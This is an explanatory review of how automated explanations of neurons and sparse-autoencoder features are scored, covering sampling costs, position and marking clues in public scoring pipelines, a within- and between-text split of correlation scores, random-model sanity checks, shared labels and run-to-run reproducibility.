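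where ā is the neuron's activation minus its mean and c̄ is the label minus its mean. Nobody knows the labels before people have rated the images, so the researchers used guesses from SigLIP. They drew 80% of the images by this rule and 20% uniformly, so that every image had some chance of selection, and then applied the p/q weights. The published version puts the saving over uniform sampling at about 13 times, rather than 30.

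Rating errors are a separate problem. The researchers estimated that raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were wrong about 23% of the time. If one such rater labeled every image for a neuron that is active on 0.1% of them, even a perfect explanation would have a correlation of only about 0.04, because wrong "yes" labels would far outnumber right ones. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is. With a prior of 5%, two "yes" votes out of three give a 15% chance that the concept is present, although a majority vote would count it as present. This method cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third.

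Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered five explanation methods and 100 neurons from each of two image models, with 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged a correlation of only about 0.2. *Beyond Top Activations* describes it as the only one of the five designed to explain the whole range of activations. Two newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the strongest activations and produced overly specific explanations.

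The sampling rule suits these image neurons better than sparse features. For an on-off feature that is active on 0.1% of inputs, |ā| is about 1 where the feature is active and 0.001 elsewhere. Even with perfect guesses about the labels, over 99% of the draws would be correct matches. An explanation twice as broad as it should be would produce a false alarm in about one draw in 1,000, no more often than under uniform sampling. To test precision on sparse features, researchers would also need to sample inputs that fit the explanation, whether or not they activate the feature.

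## Scores earned without reading the explanation

The way researchers cut and mark sample texts can reveal the activations that a simulator is meant to predict. In a December 2026 preprint, Chen scored simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of the text, only a token's position, which tokens carry marks, and which text a token comes from. Three of the four public pipelines Chen examined contained clues of this kind, and some of the rules outscored language models that had read the explanations. Van der Ben and colleagues had already varied the settings of such pipelines, but their method could not have revealed clues present under every setting, because those cause no variation in scores.

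### The middle token

For each feature of one SAE trained on GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia stores 17-token excerpts centered on the feature's strongest activation. Chen drew 500 features at random and found the peak on the ninth token, the middle one, in 91.3% of the activating excerpts. A rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

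Suppose a feature has 25 excerpts of 17 tokens each. In 20 of them it activates only on the middle token, always with the same strength, and in the other five it is inactive. Predicting the middle token in every excerpt, as the rule does, gives a correlation of 0.89, whatever the feature responds to. The rule scores lower on real features because their peaks vary in height and they often activate on neighboring tokens too.

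Simulators that read the explanations did worse than the rule. Chen tested them on 49 features from the start of the same dictionary, chosen separately from the random 500. The rule scored 0.72 on these features, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.39, and Jev scored 0.48. Jev, which Chen used for most of the experiments, is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text.

Not every dataset has this weakness. Neuronpedia's excerpts for the larger model Gemma 2 2B are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere, so the rule scores 0.003. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, centers its excerpts on the peak, but its judge only has to pick which of 14 unmarked, shuffled texts activate the feature, so knowing where a peak would be doesn't help.

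### Counting marks in fuzzing data

Because fuzzing asks about marked tokens, the texts that don't activate the feature need marks too. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page says that random tokens in these texts are highlighted "with the same proportion" as in the activating texts, but Chen found that the code counts tokens differently for the two kinds of text. In an activating text, it marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. In a non-activating text, the number of tokens it marks is the average number with any activation, rounded up.

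Suppose a feature's activations on "over the moon" are 2, 1 and 10. The code marks only "moon", because the other two values are below 3. If the other activating texts look similar, each non-activating text gets three marks. Anyone who knows this can tell the activating texts from the non-activating ones by counting the marks.

In Neuronpedia's data for GPT-2, non-activating texts averaged 3.6 marks and activating texts averaged 1.9. For Gemma 2 2B, the averages were 19.9 and 9.2. The next table gives the balanced accuracy of several rules. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating texts judged correctly and the share of non-activating texts judged correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

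| Rule or scorer | GPT-2 (1,001 runs) | Gemma 2 2B (27 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" unless the text has the number of marks used for non-activating texts | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| "Yes" if the text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| "Yes" if the marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| "Yes" if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.552 |
| Language models that read the explanation | 0.838 | 0.794 |

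The first rule has an unfair advantage because it needs a number that the code calculates from the real activations. The second and third need only the marks, but Chen thought of them after seeing the results, so Chen fixed both rules and then tested them on 500 other GPT-2 features. They scored 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The Gemma sample is too small to tell whether the second rule beats the language models there.

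The middle-token rule does well on GPT-2 partly by accident. The code resets its random number generator to the same seed before choosing which tokens to mark, so the marks on non-activating texts repeatedly fall in the same places and almost never in the middle. If the positions were truly random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models.

Neuronpedia saved the models' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks by rerunning the scoring code. The code also shuffles the texts, in an order that depends on the seed and the number of marks. The rerun reproduced the saved order in all 2,030 runs, which is strong evidence that the reconstruction is right for the non-activating texts. The matching order can't confirm the 30% threshold for activating texts, because that threshold involves no randomness.

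EleutherAI's current scoring software, delphi, has a different flaw. It marks the same position in every non-activating text, and Chen found a mark there in only 4.3% of activating texts. Checking that position, without reading the explanation, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

A judge could score well without reading the explanation even if correctly and wrongly marked texts had the same average number of marks. In its 2024 description of fuzzing, EleutherAI set the number of marks on wrongly marked texts to the average number across all examples. Suppose correctly marked texts have one, two or three marks equally often, and wrongly marked texts always have two. A judge that answers "yes" unless a text has two marks is right for every wrongly marked text and two thirds of the correctly marked ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.83.

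Chen gives the general limit. For any rule that uses only the marks,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two groups in how often any pattern of marks occurs. In the example, all of the wrongly marked texts have two marks but only a third of the others do, so TV is 2/3 and the limit is 0.83. If every pattern is equally common in both groups, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing.

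### The level and order of OpenAI's texts

A predictor can also earn a positive score on OpenAI's top-and-random samples without distinguishing between the tokens of a text, because the top texts have much higher activations than the random ones. Chen took 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release and replaced each token's prediction with the true average activation of its text. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.288 with the real activations, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160 on the same texts.

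These predictions require the true activations, so no real simulator could make them, but they show the highest score anyone could get by judging whole texts. Chen also tested a cruder rule that needs no activations. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top texts first, so Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every token in the rest. This rule scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

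GPT-4 did not see the order of the files, so it can't have used that order. The comparison shows how many points a simulator can earn by telling top texts from random ones, without knowing which words matter.

### Splitting the correlation within and between texts

The correlation can be split into one part for predicting which texts have high activations and another for predicting which tokens do within each text. Let aᵢₜ be the real activation on token t of text i, āᵢ the average in that text, and ā the average over all tokens. Then

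aᵢₜ − ā = (aᵢₜ − āᵢ) + (āᵢ − ā)

The first term on the right is the token's deviation from its own text's average, and the second is the text's deviation from the overall average. The simulated activations sᵢₜ split in the same way. Multiplying the real and simulated deviations and adding over all tokens would normally give four sums, but two of them are zero because the deviations from a text's own average cancel out within that text. This leaves

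Σ(aᵢₜ − ā)(sᵢₜ − s̄) = Σ(aᵢₜ − āᵢ)(sᵢₜ − s̄ᵢ) + Σ(āᵢ − ā)(s̄ᵢ − s̄)

Dividing by the denominator of the Pearson correlation gives

r = r_w √(1 − η_a²) √(1 − η_s²) + r_b η_a η_s

- r_w is the correlation between real and simulated deviations from each text's own average.
- r_b is the correlation between the real and simulated averages of the texts, with longer texts counting for more.
- η_a² is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between texts, Σ(āᵢ − ā)² / Σ(aᵢₜ − ā)².
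- η_s² is the same share for the simulated activations.

The first term is the within-text part of the score, and the second is the between-text part. If r_w or r_b is undefined because one of the series does not vary, its term counts as zero. A simulator that predicts the same value throughout each text has an η_s of 1, so its score is r_b η_a. This can't exceed η_a, which is where the ceiling of 0.288 comes from.

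For example, suppose a feature's activations are (0, 8, 0, 0) in one four-token text and (0, 0, 0, 0) in another. The text averages are 2 and 0, and the overall average is 1. The squared deviations from the overall average add up to 56, of which 48 comes from variation within the first text and 8 from the difference between the two text averages, so η_a² is 8/56 and η_a is about 0.38.

| Prediction, first text | Prediction, second text | Within-text part | Between-text part | r |
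|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 8, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1 |
| (2, 6, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| (0, 8, 0, 0) | (0, 8, 0, 0) | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The last prediction identifies the right text but not the right token, yet its between-text part is larger than the perfect prediction's. A large between-text part therefore does not by itself indicate quality.

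The between-text part of the score shows that the simulator predicted which texts activate the feature more, and a good explanation may be the reason. If a feature is active throughout legal documents, "legal documents" is an accurate explanation, and much of its score should come from differences between texts. But if the feature is active only on the word "plaintiff", the same explanation is far too broad, yet it still earns the between-text part whenever the top texts are about law and the random ones are not.

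Robinson's 1950 sociology paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* shows a version of this problem in census data, using a rearranged form of the same equation to compare correlations among people with correlations among regions. In the 1930 US census, foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (a correlation of 0.118), but across the nine census divisions, illiteracy was lower where more people were foreign-born (−0.619). A correlation across text averages is just as unreliable a guide to the correlation across individual tokens.

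A high within-text part doesn't prove that an explanation is good either. The middle-token rule's average prediction is the same in every 17-token excerpt, so its between-text part is zero and its whole score of 0.732 comes from the within-text part.

The split is most worrying for low scores. The between-text part can't exceed η_a, so if a neuron has an η_a of 0.288 and a score of 0.8, at least 0.51 of that score must come from within texts. A score of around 0.15, OpenAI's average, could come entirely from recognizing the right texts.

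Separating out the within-text part of a score can also change how we read a comparison between simulators. On the 400 neurons, using GPT-4's explanations, Chen found that Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 scored 0.160, but only 0.010 of the 0.037 difference came from the within-text part. Jev's average rank correlation was slightly lower than GPT-4's (0.074 against 0.083), although that difference could be due to chance.

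### Do scorers use the clues?

If the data contains a clue to the right answer, a model could score well without the explanation, but that doesn't show that any model does. The same issue came up in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Researchers found that models could often answer correctly from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had used telltale words.

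Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on hypotheses alone and another on premises and hypotheses together. On a standard dataset, their accuracies were 70% and 91%. The researchers then rewrote premises in six ways that changed the correct answer while the hypothesis stayed the same. The second model was right at least 76% of the time for five kinds of change and 42% of the time for the other. It was mostly using the premise, although the hypothesis alone was enough to answer most of the standard dataset correctly.

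Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test by swapping in a premise from another example and checking whether the model changed its answer. They tested ten datasets covering four tasks and found that reliance on shortcuts depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 became less attentive to the swapped part when they gave it more worked examples, though its accuracy improved. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model is paying more attention to the part that matters.

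Chen ran similar checks on two of the language models behind Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores. A model that relied on the middle-token clue should wrongly reject activating texts whose middle token has no mark. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted these texts 24 percentage points less often than other activating texts from the same run. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was about 4 points, which could be chance. Texts with an unmarked middle token may simply be harder, but to explain these results they would have to be much harder for Gemini than for Llama. Neither model appeared to be counting marks.

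Removing the clue is a more direct test. Chen gave each non-activating text the marks of an activating text of the same length, which reduced the scores of the middle-token and counting rules to about 0.5. When Llama 3.1 70B was run again on both versions, its score changed by only −0.001, so it had not depended on the marks. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the clues, but a quarter of its answers were in an unusable format.

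These models had no obvious way of learning that extra marks meant "no". A model trained on such data could learn this, so Chen trained a small language model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using Neuronpedia's excerpts for 360 features and testing on 100 others. It scored 0.526 with explanations. An identical model trained without explanations scored 0.438, which is 83% of that. Part of this second score may come from learning which words tend to activate features in general, since the model could read the text. The model trained with explanations kept only 12% of its score when Chen left the explanation blank, too little to meet the criterion Chen had set in advance for calling it a shortcut. But it had never seen a blank explanation in training, so this is weak evidence that it was relying on the explanations. On new texts without the position clue, the score of the model trained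 with explanations fell to 0.193.

### Real and shuffled explanations

The simplest way to find out whether a scorer uses an explanation is to give it the explanation of a different feature. If the score hardly changes, the scorer must be basing its answers on something other than the explanation. EleutherAI's 2024 experiments included a control with random explanations.

For this test, Chen took excerpts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each of 49 features has five 64-token excerpts that activate it and five random ones. Chen cut the activating excerpts so that the peak was equally likely to fall at any position, which lowered the middle-token rule's score to 0.003.

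| Simulator | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Jev scored higher with the real explanation for 46 of the 49 features, so it was using the explanations. Most of its score, 0.285, came from predicting how activation varies within each text. Predicting each text's true average activation would score 0.166 on these excerpts. Jev beat that baseline for 34 features, but the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the paper.

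The shuffled control also shows that Jev uses the explanations for OpenAI's neurons, because Jev's score fell from 0.197 to 0.017 when they were shuffled. Even so, a simple rule based on the file order can score higher, at 0.227, without using the explanations.

However, even a flawed explanation can easily pass the control. For the "stop" neuron, the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would score much higher than one about legal terms.

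Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's excerpts than on the new ones (0.478 against 0.331), which might suggest that it was exploiting the position clue after all. To check, Chen cut the same passages in four ways:

| Length of excerpt | Peak in the middle | Peak anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| 64 tokens | 0.380 | 0.385 |

The length of the excerpt caused the difference, not the position of the peak. One likely reason is that longer excerpts contain more inactive tokens that the simulator can wrongly predict to be active. Scores from excerpts of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even when neither set of excerpts hints at where the feature activates.

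### Do the clues change rankings?

A clue that raised every score equally would do little harm to comparisons between features. Chen tested whether the position clue changes how features rank, and decided in advance to count the result as evidence of harm only if Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts correlated clearly more strongly with the middle-token rule's scores than with Jev's scores on the new excerpts. Across the 49 features, the rank correlation was 0.512 with the middle-token rule and 0.732 with the new excerpts, so the test did not show that the clue reorders features.

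This is weak reassurance, because a clue could reorder many features without predicting the scores better than Jev's own results on clean texts do. When Chen applied the rule to artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it began to detect harm only when the position clue made up about 60% of the mixture. Chen also planted a clue in real texts by repeating the middle token. The rule never detected harm in 200 trials with the clue planted for half of the features. But the planted clue had barely changed the ranking, so there was little harm to detect, and nobody knows how well the test would detect a real reordering.

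Two other comparisons held up fairly well. Explanations by GPT-4o mini beat those by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.098 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and by 0.062 on the new ones, though the 0.062 gap could be chance. The second comparison was between two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for the larger and 0.73 for the smaller. The counting rule favors the smaller dictionary by 0.028, so a scorer that counted marks would have narrowed the published gap rather than created it. When Chen rescored the two dictionaries with Llama 3.1 70B, removing the clues changed the gap by only 0.004. But that run did not reproduce the published advantage, so it can't confirm that the larger dictionary is better.

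### Four checks for reporting scores

Chen proposes that benchmarks adopt four practices.

1. Report the best score achieved by a rule that ignores the explanation, next to every score from a model.
2. Cut excerpts so that the peak can be anywhere, and include the special token that marks the beginning of a text when computing activations.
3. In fuzzing, draw the marks for non-activating texts from the same distribution as the marks for activating ones.
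4. Report the within-text part of every simulation score.

For the first check, Chen sets a strict standard, counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule on the same items and a shuffled explanation's score does not. Jev's result on OpenAI's neurons did not beat the best rule, even though the explanations accounted for nearly all of its score. The standard sensibly guards against reading too much into the size of a score, but the shuffled control is the better test of whether the scorer used the explanation.

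The beginning-of-text token mentioned in the second check matters a great deal for GPT-2, because researchers who left it out would be grading explanations against the wrong activations. When Chen recomputed the activations for Neuronpedia's excerpts without this token, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the token was included. Without the token, GPT-2 produces an abnormally large internal state for the first word, and the SAE assigns most of its activation to that word.

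The third check takes almost no work, because the software can copy the marks from activating texts. The fourth needs no new data either, but reports should give the within-text part alongside the total rather than in place of it, because for a feature that is active throughout legal documents, most of what a correct explanation can predict is how activation differs between texts.

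## Random models, shared labels and repeated runs

Even when a scorer relies on the explanation, as Chen's shuffled control showed Jev does, a high score may not mean that the model learned the feature in training, that the explanation distinguishes this feature from the rest of the dictionary, or that another run would give a similar score. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on these three inferences, although most used detection or fuzzing rather than a correlation.

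### Features of untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models of the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the originals in mean and variance
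- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token starts as a new random vector

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 random features from each SAE and judged the explanations. The main score was fuzzing, with detection as a second check. Each score is the chance that the judge ranks a correct item above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Heap and colleagues did not run simulation scoring because of its cost, and relied on earlier evidence that fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores.

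The paper plots the scores as curves and gives no table of values. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves of the trained and random versions overlap, while the control stays near chance. Heap and colleagues report that random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models and that the gap narrowed in larger ones. Clues in the marking of the texts probably did not produce the high scores, because a judge using them should have done well on the control too.

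A random model can have explainable features because it treats each word consistently. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of mostly zeros that records which few directions are present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z has not, so an SAE may still find a feature that is active whenever the word "tasks" appears. In the control, "tasks" starts as a different vector each time, so there is no consistent pattern to find. A real network also has nonlinear steps and mixes information between tokens. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve this sparse structure or even add to it, but they did not settle which effect matters more.

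They measured how concentrated each feature was on particular tokens by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token i in its top texts. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay lower in random ones. In random models, features with higher entropy usually had lower scores. Only the trained model also had features with both high entropy and high scores.

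An average score can hide this difference. Suppose 90% of a random model's features respond to single words and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.55, for an average of 0.91. If half of a trained model's features score 0.95 and the other half are more abstract and score 0.80, the average is lower, at 0.875, even though the explainer did much better on the difficult features.

The explanations may still deserve their scores. If a feature is active only on "papers", then "the word 'papers'" is an honest and complete explanation, even if the model was never trained. A high score is therefore not evidence that the model learned something.

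The printed examples raise more doubt about honesty. One feature of a random model was active on "Stark", as in "Tony Stark" and "Starkville", but Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another feature was active on "tasks" in its top texts, but its explanation also mentioned responsibilities and jobs. Random counterexamples rarely contain such words, so neither fuzzing nor top-and-random simulation would penalize the second explanation much.

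It is unclear whether simulation scores would also fail to separate trained from random models. Single-word features should be easy to simulate if the explanation names the word and the activation is steady. In the "tasks" example, the three highest activations were 130, 129 and 128. However, Heap and colleagues note that the rank-correlation scores from Bricken and colleagues did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. That model was very small, and Heap and colleagues also saw the largest gap between trained and random models in small models.

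### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, holding either the encoder, which computes the activations, or the decoder, which rebuilds the internal state, at or near its random starting values. They then measured detection accuracy on 200 features per SAE, using 50 activating and 50 random texts for each feature.

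A fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, and one whose decoder had to stay near its random starting values averaged 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that a high score does not show an SAE has learned meaningful features. But the encoder was free to learn in this test, and it determines when a feature is active, which is what the explanation describes.

The decoder also had more freedom than "near its random start" suggests, because each of its vectors only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A vector can meet this condition and still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to the start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a random vector. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a close match with any given direction is practically impossible, but a partial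 match may be enough. With stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95, scores on two other benchmarks held up fairly well, but the paper gives no detection scores for these limits.

Freezing the encoder tests explanations better because it fixes in advance the direction each feature responds to. Only about 30% of these features scored above 0.7, so their average can't have been higher than 0.79. Detection scores therefore distinguished this SAE from the trained one. Still, if the sample was representative, about 22,000 features in the dictionary scored fairly well despite having random encoder directions.

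Other comparisons show that automated scores can detect large differences. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a detection accuracy of 0.866 for neurons in a model designed for sparse activity, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations on two image datasets. Scores that matched features to annotated concepts by F1 were clearly lower without training, while some other scores were nearly the same.

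### One label on 101 features

An explanation can describe a feature correctly and also fit many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often this happened among 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labeled by hand for an earlier study. The researchers used only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature, and 40% with at least nine others. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features at 18 places in the two models.

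McCann also calculated how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. Identifying one of N features takes log₂ N bits of information. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits. The average over all features is

H(F | A) = Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

where nₐ is the number of features with label a, and the sum runs over all labels. Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and 2.85 bits remain after reading the label. This is like choosing among about seven equally likely features.

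The figures may not apply to a whole dictionary. Many of the common labels concern singular and plural forms, and McCann acknowledges that the dataset covers many Gemma features in the same area. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appeared in more than one layer, so knowing the layer would narrow the choice further. The paper's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, do not add up to 722, even without the one duplicate it mentions.

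People wrote these labels, which averaged three words, and nobody selected them by score. McCann expects automated explanations to overlap at least as much but did not measure this. Automated explanations are often longer, so two of them are less likely to match word for word, but they can still mean the same thing.

An explanation can be honest and complete without singling out one feature. "Plural nouns" would be an honest and complete explanation of all 101 features if each of them were active on plural nouns and nothing else. But the annotators' notes restrict some of the features to "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", which suggests that this is not the case. Of the 70 features in the dataset with notes, 39 had a qualification such as "mostly" or "sometimes". The annotators had recorded a more accurate description, but the short label left it out.

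### When a shared label lowers the score

McCann argues that scores computed one feature at a time can't detect shared labels. In the proof, two features have the same explanation and are active on exactly the same test texts. A detection score depends only on the explanation and on which texts activate the feature, so both features get the same score. The proof is correct, but it covers only features that are active on the same test texts, and the shared label describes those features equally well.

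McCann says, without proving it, that a similar argument applies to simulation scores. The condition has to be stricter because simulation also uses activation strength. The two series of activations must be identical except for a positive scale factor and a constant offset. For example, the earlier feature has ten strong French words and forty weak Spanish ones, and a second feature could have the two strengths reversed. Both are active on the same 50 tokens, so a yes-or-no score cannot distinguish them. But the explanation "French and Spanish words" correlates at 0.74 with the first feature and 0.93 with the second.

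If the features do behave differently, a shared label can't get a high simulation score for all of them on the same texts. Suppose the simulator's predictions from one label have a correlation of r with each of m features, and let c be the average correlation between pairs of those features. Rescale each feature's activations to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then average them across the features. The variance of this average is (1 + (m − 1)c)/m. Its correlation with the predictions is r divided by the square root of that variance, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Therefore

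c ≥ (mr² − 1)/(m − 1)

If the label "plural nouns" scored 0.9 for all 101 features on the same texts, the average correlation between features would have to be at least 0.81. At a score of 0.5, the minimum would be 0.24. A label can therefore score very well across a large group of features only if their activations are similar.

Top-and-random sampling removes this protection because each feature has its own test texts. Suppose two features are both labeled "diseases", but one is active only on names of infections and the other only on names of cancers. If each feature's top excerpts mention only its own kind of disease and the random excerpts mention none, "diseases" scores 1 for both features, even though they are never active together. This is less of a problem for common triggers, because the random excerpts contain them too. If a feature responds to plural nouns only in algebra, and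 the top and random excerpts contain 30 plural nouns each, "plural nouns" scores 0.69.

Adding texts that activate a similar feature would show that the label "diseases" is too broad. If the infection feature's sample also included five excerpts about cancer, with as many disease names as the top excerpts, the score for "diseases" would fall to 0.71 and the score for "infections" would stay at 1. McCann proposes such a test, which compares texts on which only one of two similar features is active. The test can't separate the features covered by the proof, because they are always active together and no text activates only one of them.

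McCann also suggests dividing a detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. This would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101, even for a feature that the explanation describes perfectly. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by changing a word in the explanation.

### Scoring the same features again

A score is of little use for choosing between explanations if it changes substantially every time someone computes it. Van der Ben and colleagues scored roughly 250 features of an SAE for Pythia-160M several times, changing one step of the pipeline at a time. They used:

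- four bodies of text: the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAE was trained), the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code
- five random draws, each with ten of a feature's 100 most activating texts
- two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini
- four wordings of each explanation, the original and three paraphrases

They measured agreement between runs with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

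ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The first variance measures how much scores differ between features, and the second measures how much a single feature's scores differ between runs. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score in every run, while an ICC of 0 means that knowing which feature was scored doesn't help predict the score.

Researchers have to estimate the two variances from data. For k runs, a common estimate of the ICC is

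(MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSW)

where MSB is k times the variance of the features' average scores, and MSW is the average variance of a feature's scores across runs. The next table compares one run with two possible repeats.

| Feature | Original run | Repeat A | Repeat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

All three runs average 0.5. The estimated ICC is 0.97 between the original run and repeat A, but −0.93 between the original run and repeat B, which nearly reverses the order of the features. An estimate can be negative because a feature's scores may differ more between runs than the features' averages differ from each other.

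For Pythia-160M, the results were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Body of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. The 95% confidence interval for simulation across draws ran from −0.07 to 0.04, so a feature's score in one draw barely helped predict its score in another. The ten highest-scoring features also overlapped between draws no more than expected by chance. A larger model, Apertus-8B, showed the same pattern.

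In all five draws, the explainer described one feature in almost the same words, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. The feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was always 0.65. The explanation was about equally honest and complete each time, so the differences in simulation score must have come mainly from the texts.

The paper's main text attributes 59% of the variance in simulation scores to the choice of texts and less than 7% to the SAE's architecture. A table in the appendix gives 50% and 2%. The appendix shares for the five sources of variation add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between features, so they are best read as a comparison of the sources with one another. In both sets of figures, the choice of texts mattered far more than the choice among three SAE architectures.

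### Why the draws disagreed

These results may not apply directly to OpenAI's score. The paper describes its simulation score as a correlation across tokens, but its printed prompt calls for one number per text. If the researchers used that prompt as printed, their score measures only differences between texts, whereas much of a normal simulation score can come from differences between tokens within a text.

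The texts in each draw were also hard to rank, because all of them came from the feature's 100 strongest. If a score uses only the ten texts in its draw and there is no true correlation, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.33. The observed standard deviations within each draw were between 0.21 and 0.35, so chance could account for most or all of the apparent differences between features.

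Noise in individual scores can't explain why the average over all features changed so much:

| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

With about 240 features, chance should move the Pythia average by only about 0.02. The averages also rise and fall together in two models with different features, so something common to all the features must have changed between draws. The software may have picked the same ranks in the same order from every feature's list, and the simulator may have tended to give higher numbers to texts near the start. A draw that put stronger texts first would then raise every feature's score, regardless of the explanations. Scoring shuffled explanations on the same draws would test this.

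A shift that affects all features equally lowers this ICC but doesn't change how the features rank. Judging from the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs, removing the shift by subtracting each draw's average would raise the ICC to only about 0.12 for Pythia-160M and 0.04 for Apertus-8B. The rankings were therefore almost as unreliable as the scores.

The common shift makes it especially hard to compare scores between papers. The average simulation scores of the three SAE designs on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.60 to 0.76, but the averages of the five draws differed by up to 0.65. If two papers used different draws, the weaker SAE could easily score higher. Scoring both SAEs with the same draws would remove much of this error if the shift affects them equally.

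The high ICC across paraphrases is more encouraging, since an explanation should not gain or lose points for its style. But the researchers kept the test texts fixed, so a simulator that ignored the explanation would also have given all four wordings the same score. Gemini Flash wrote and scored the paraphrases, although the ICC was still 0.80 when GPT-4o mini wrote them. The paraphrases had to keep the original meaning, so this experiment did not test whether the score rewards an honest qualification such as "weakly" or "only in algebra".

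Fuzzing scores were much less consistent across paraphrases. In most of these experiments they averaged between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above chance, so there were only small differences between features for a repeated run to reproduce. This makes fuzzing less useful for choosing between individual explanations. It is less of a problem for Heap and colleagues, who compared averages over 100 features.

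Results can disagree between bodies of text because a feature does different things in each. One Pythia feature was explained as responding to bacteria and infections on the Pile, and to computer viruses on code. The explanations scored 0.87 and 0.79 respectively, each on the kind of text it came from. If the feature responds to both, each explanation is incomplete, and the omission isn't visible in either score. Such differences can't account for all of the disagreement, because the highest-scoring features on the Pile and on C4, which are both general text, also overlapped no more than chance would predict.

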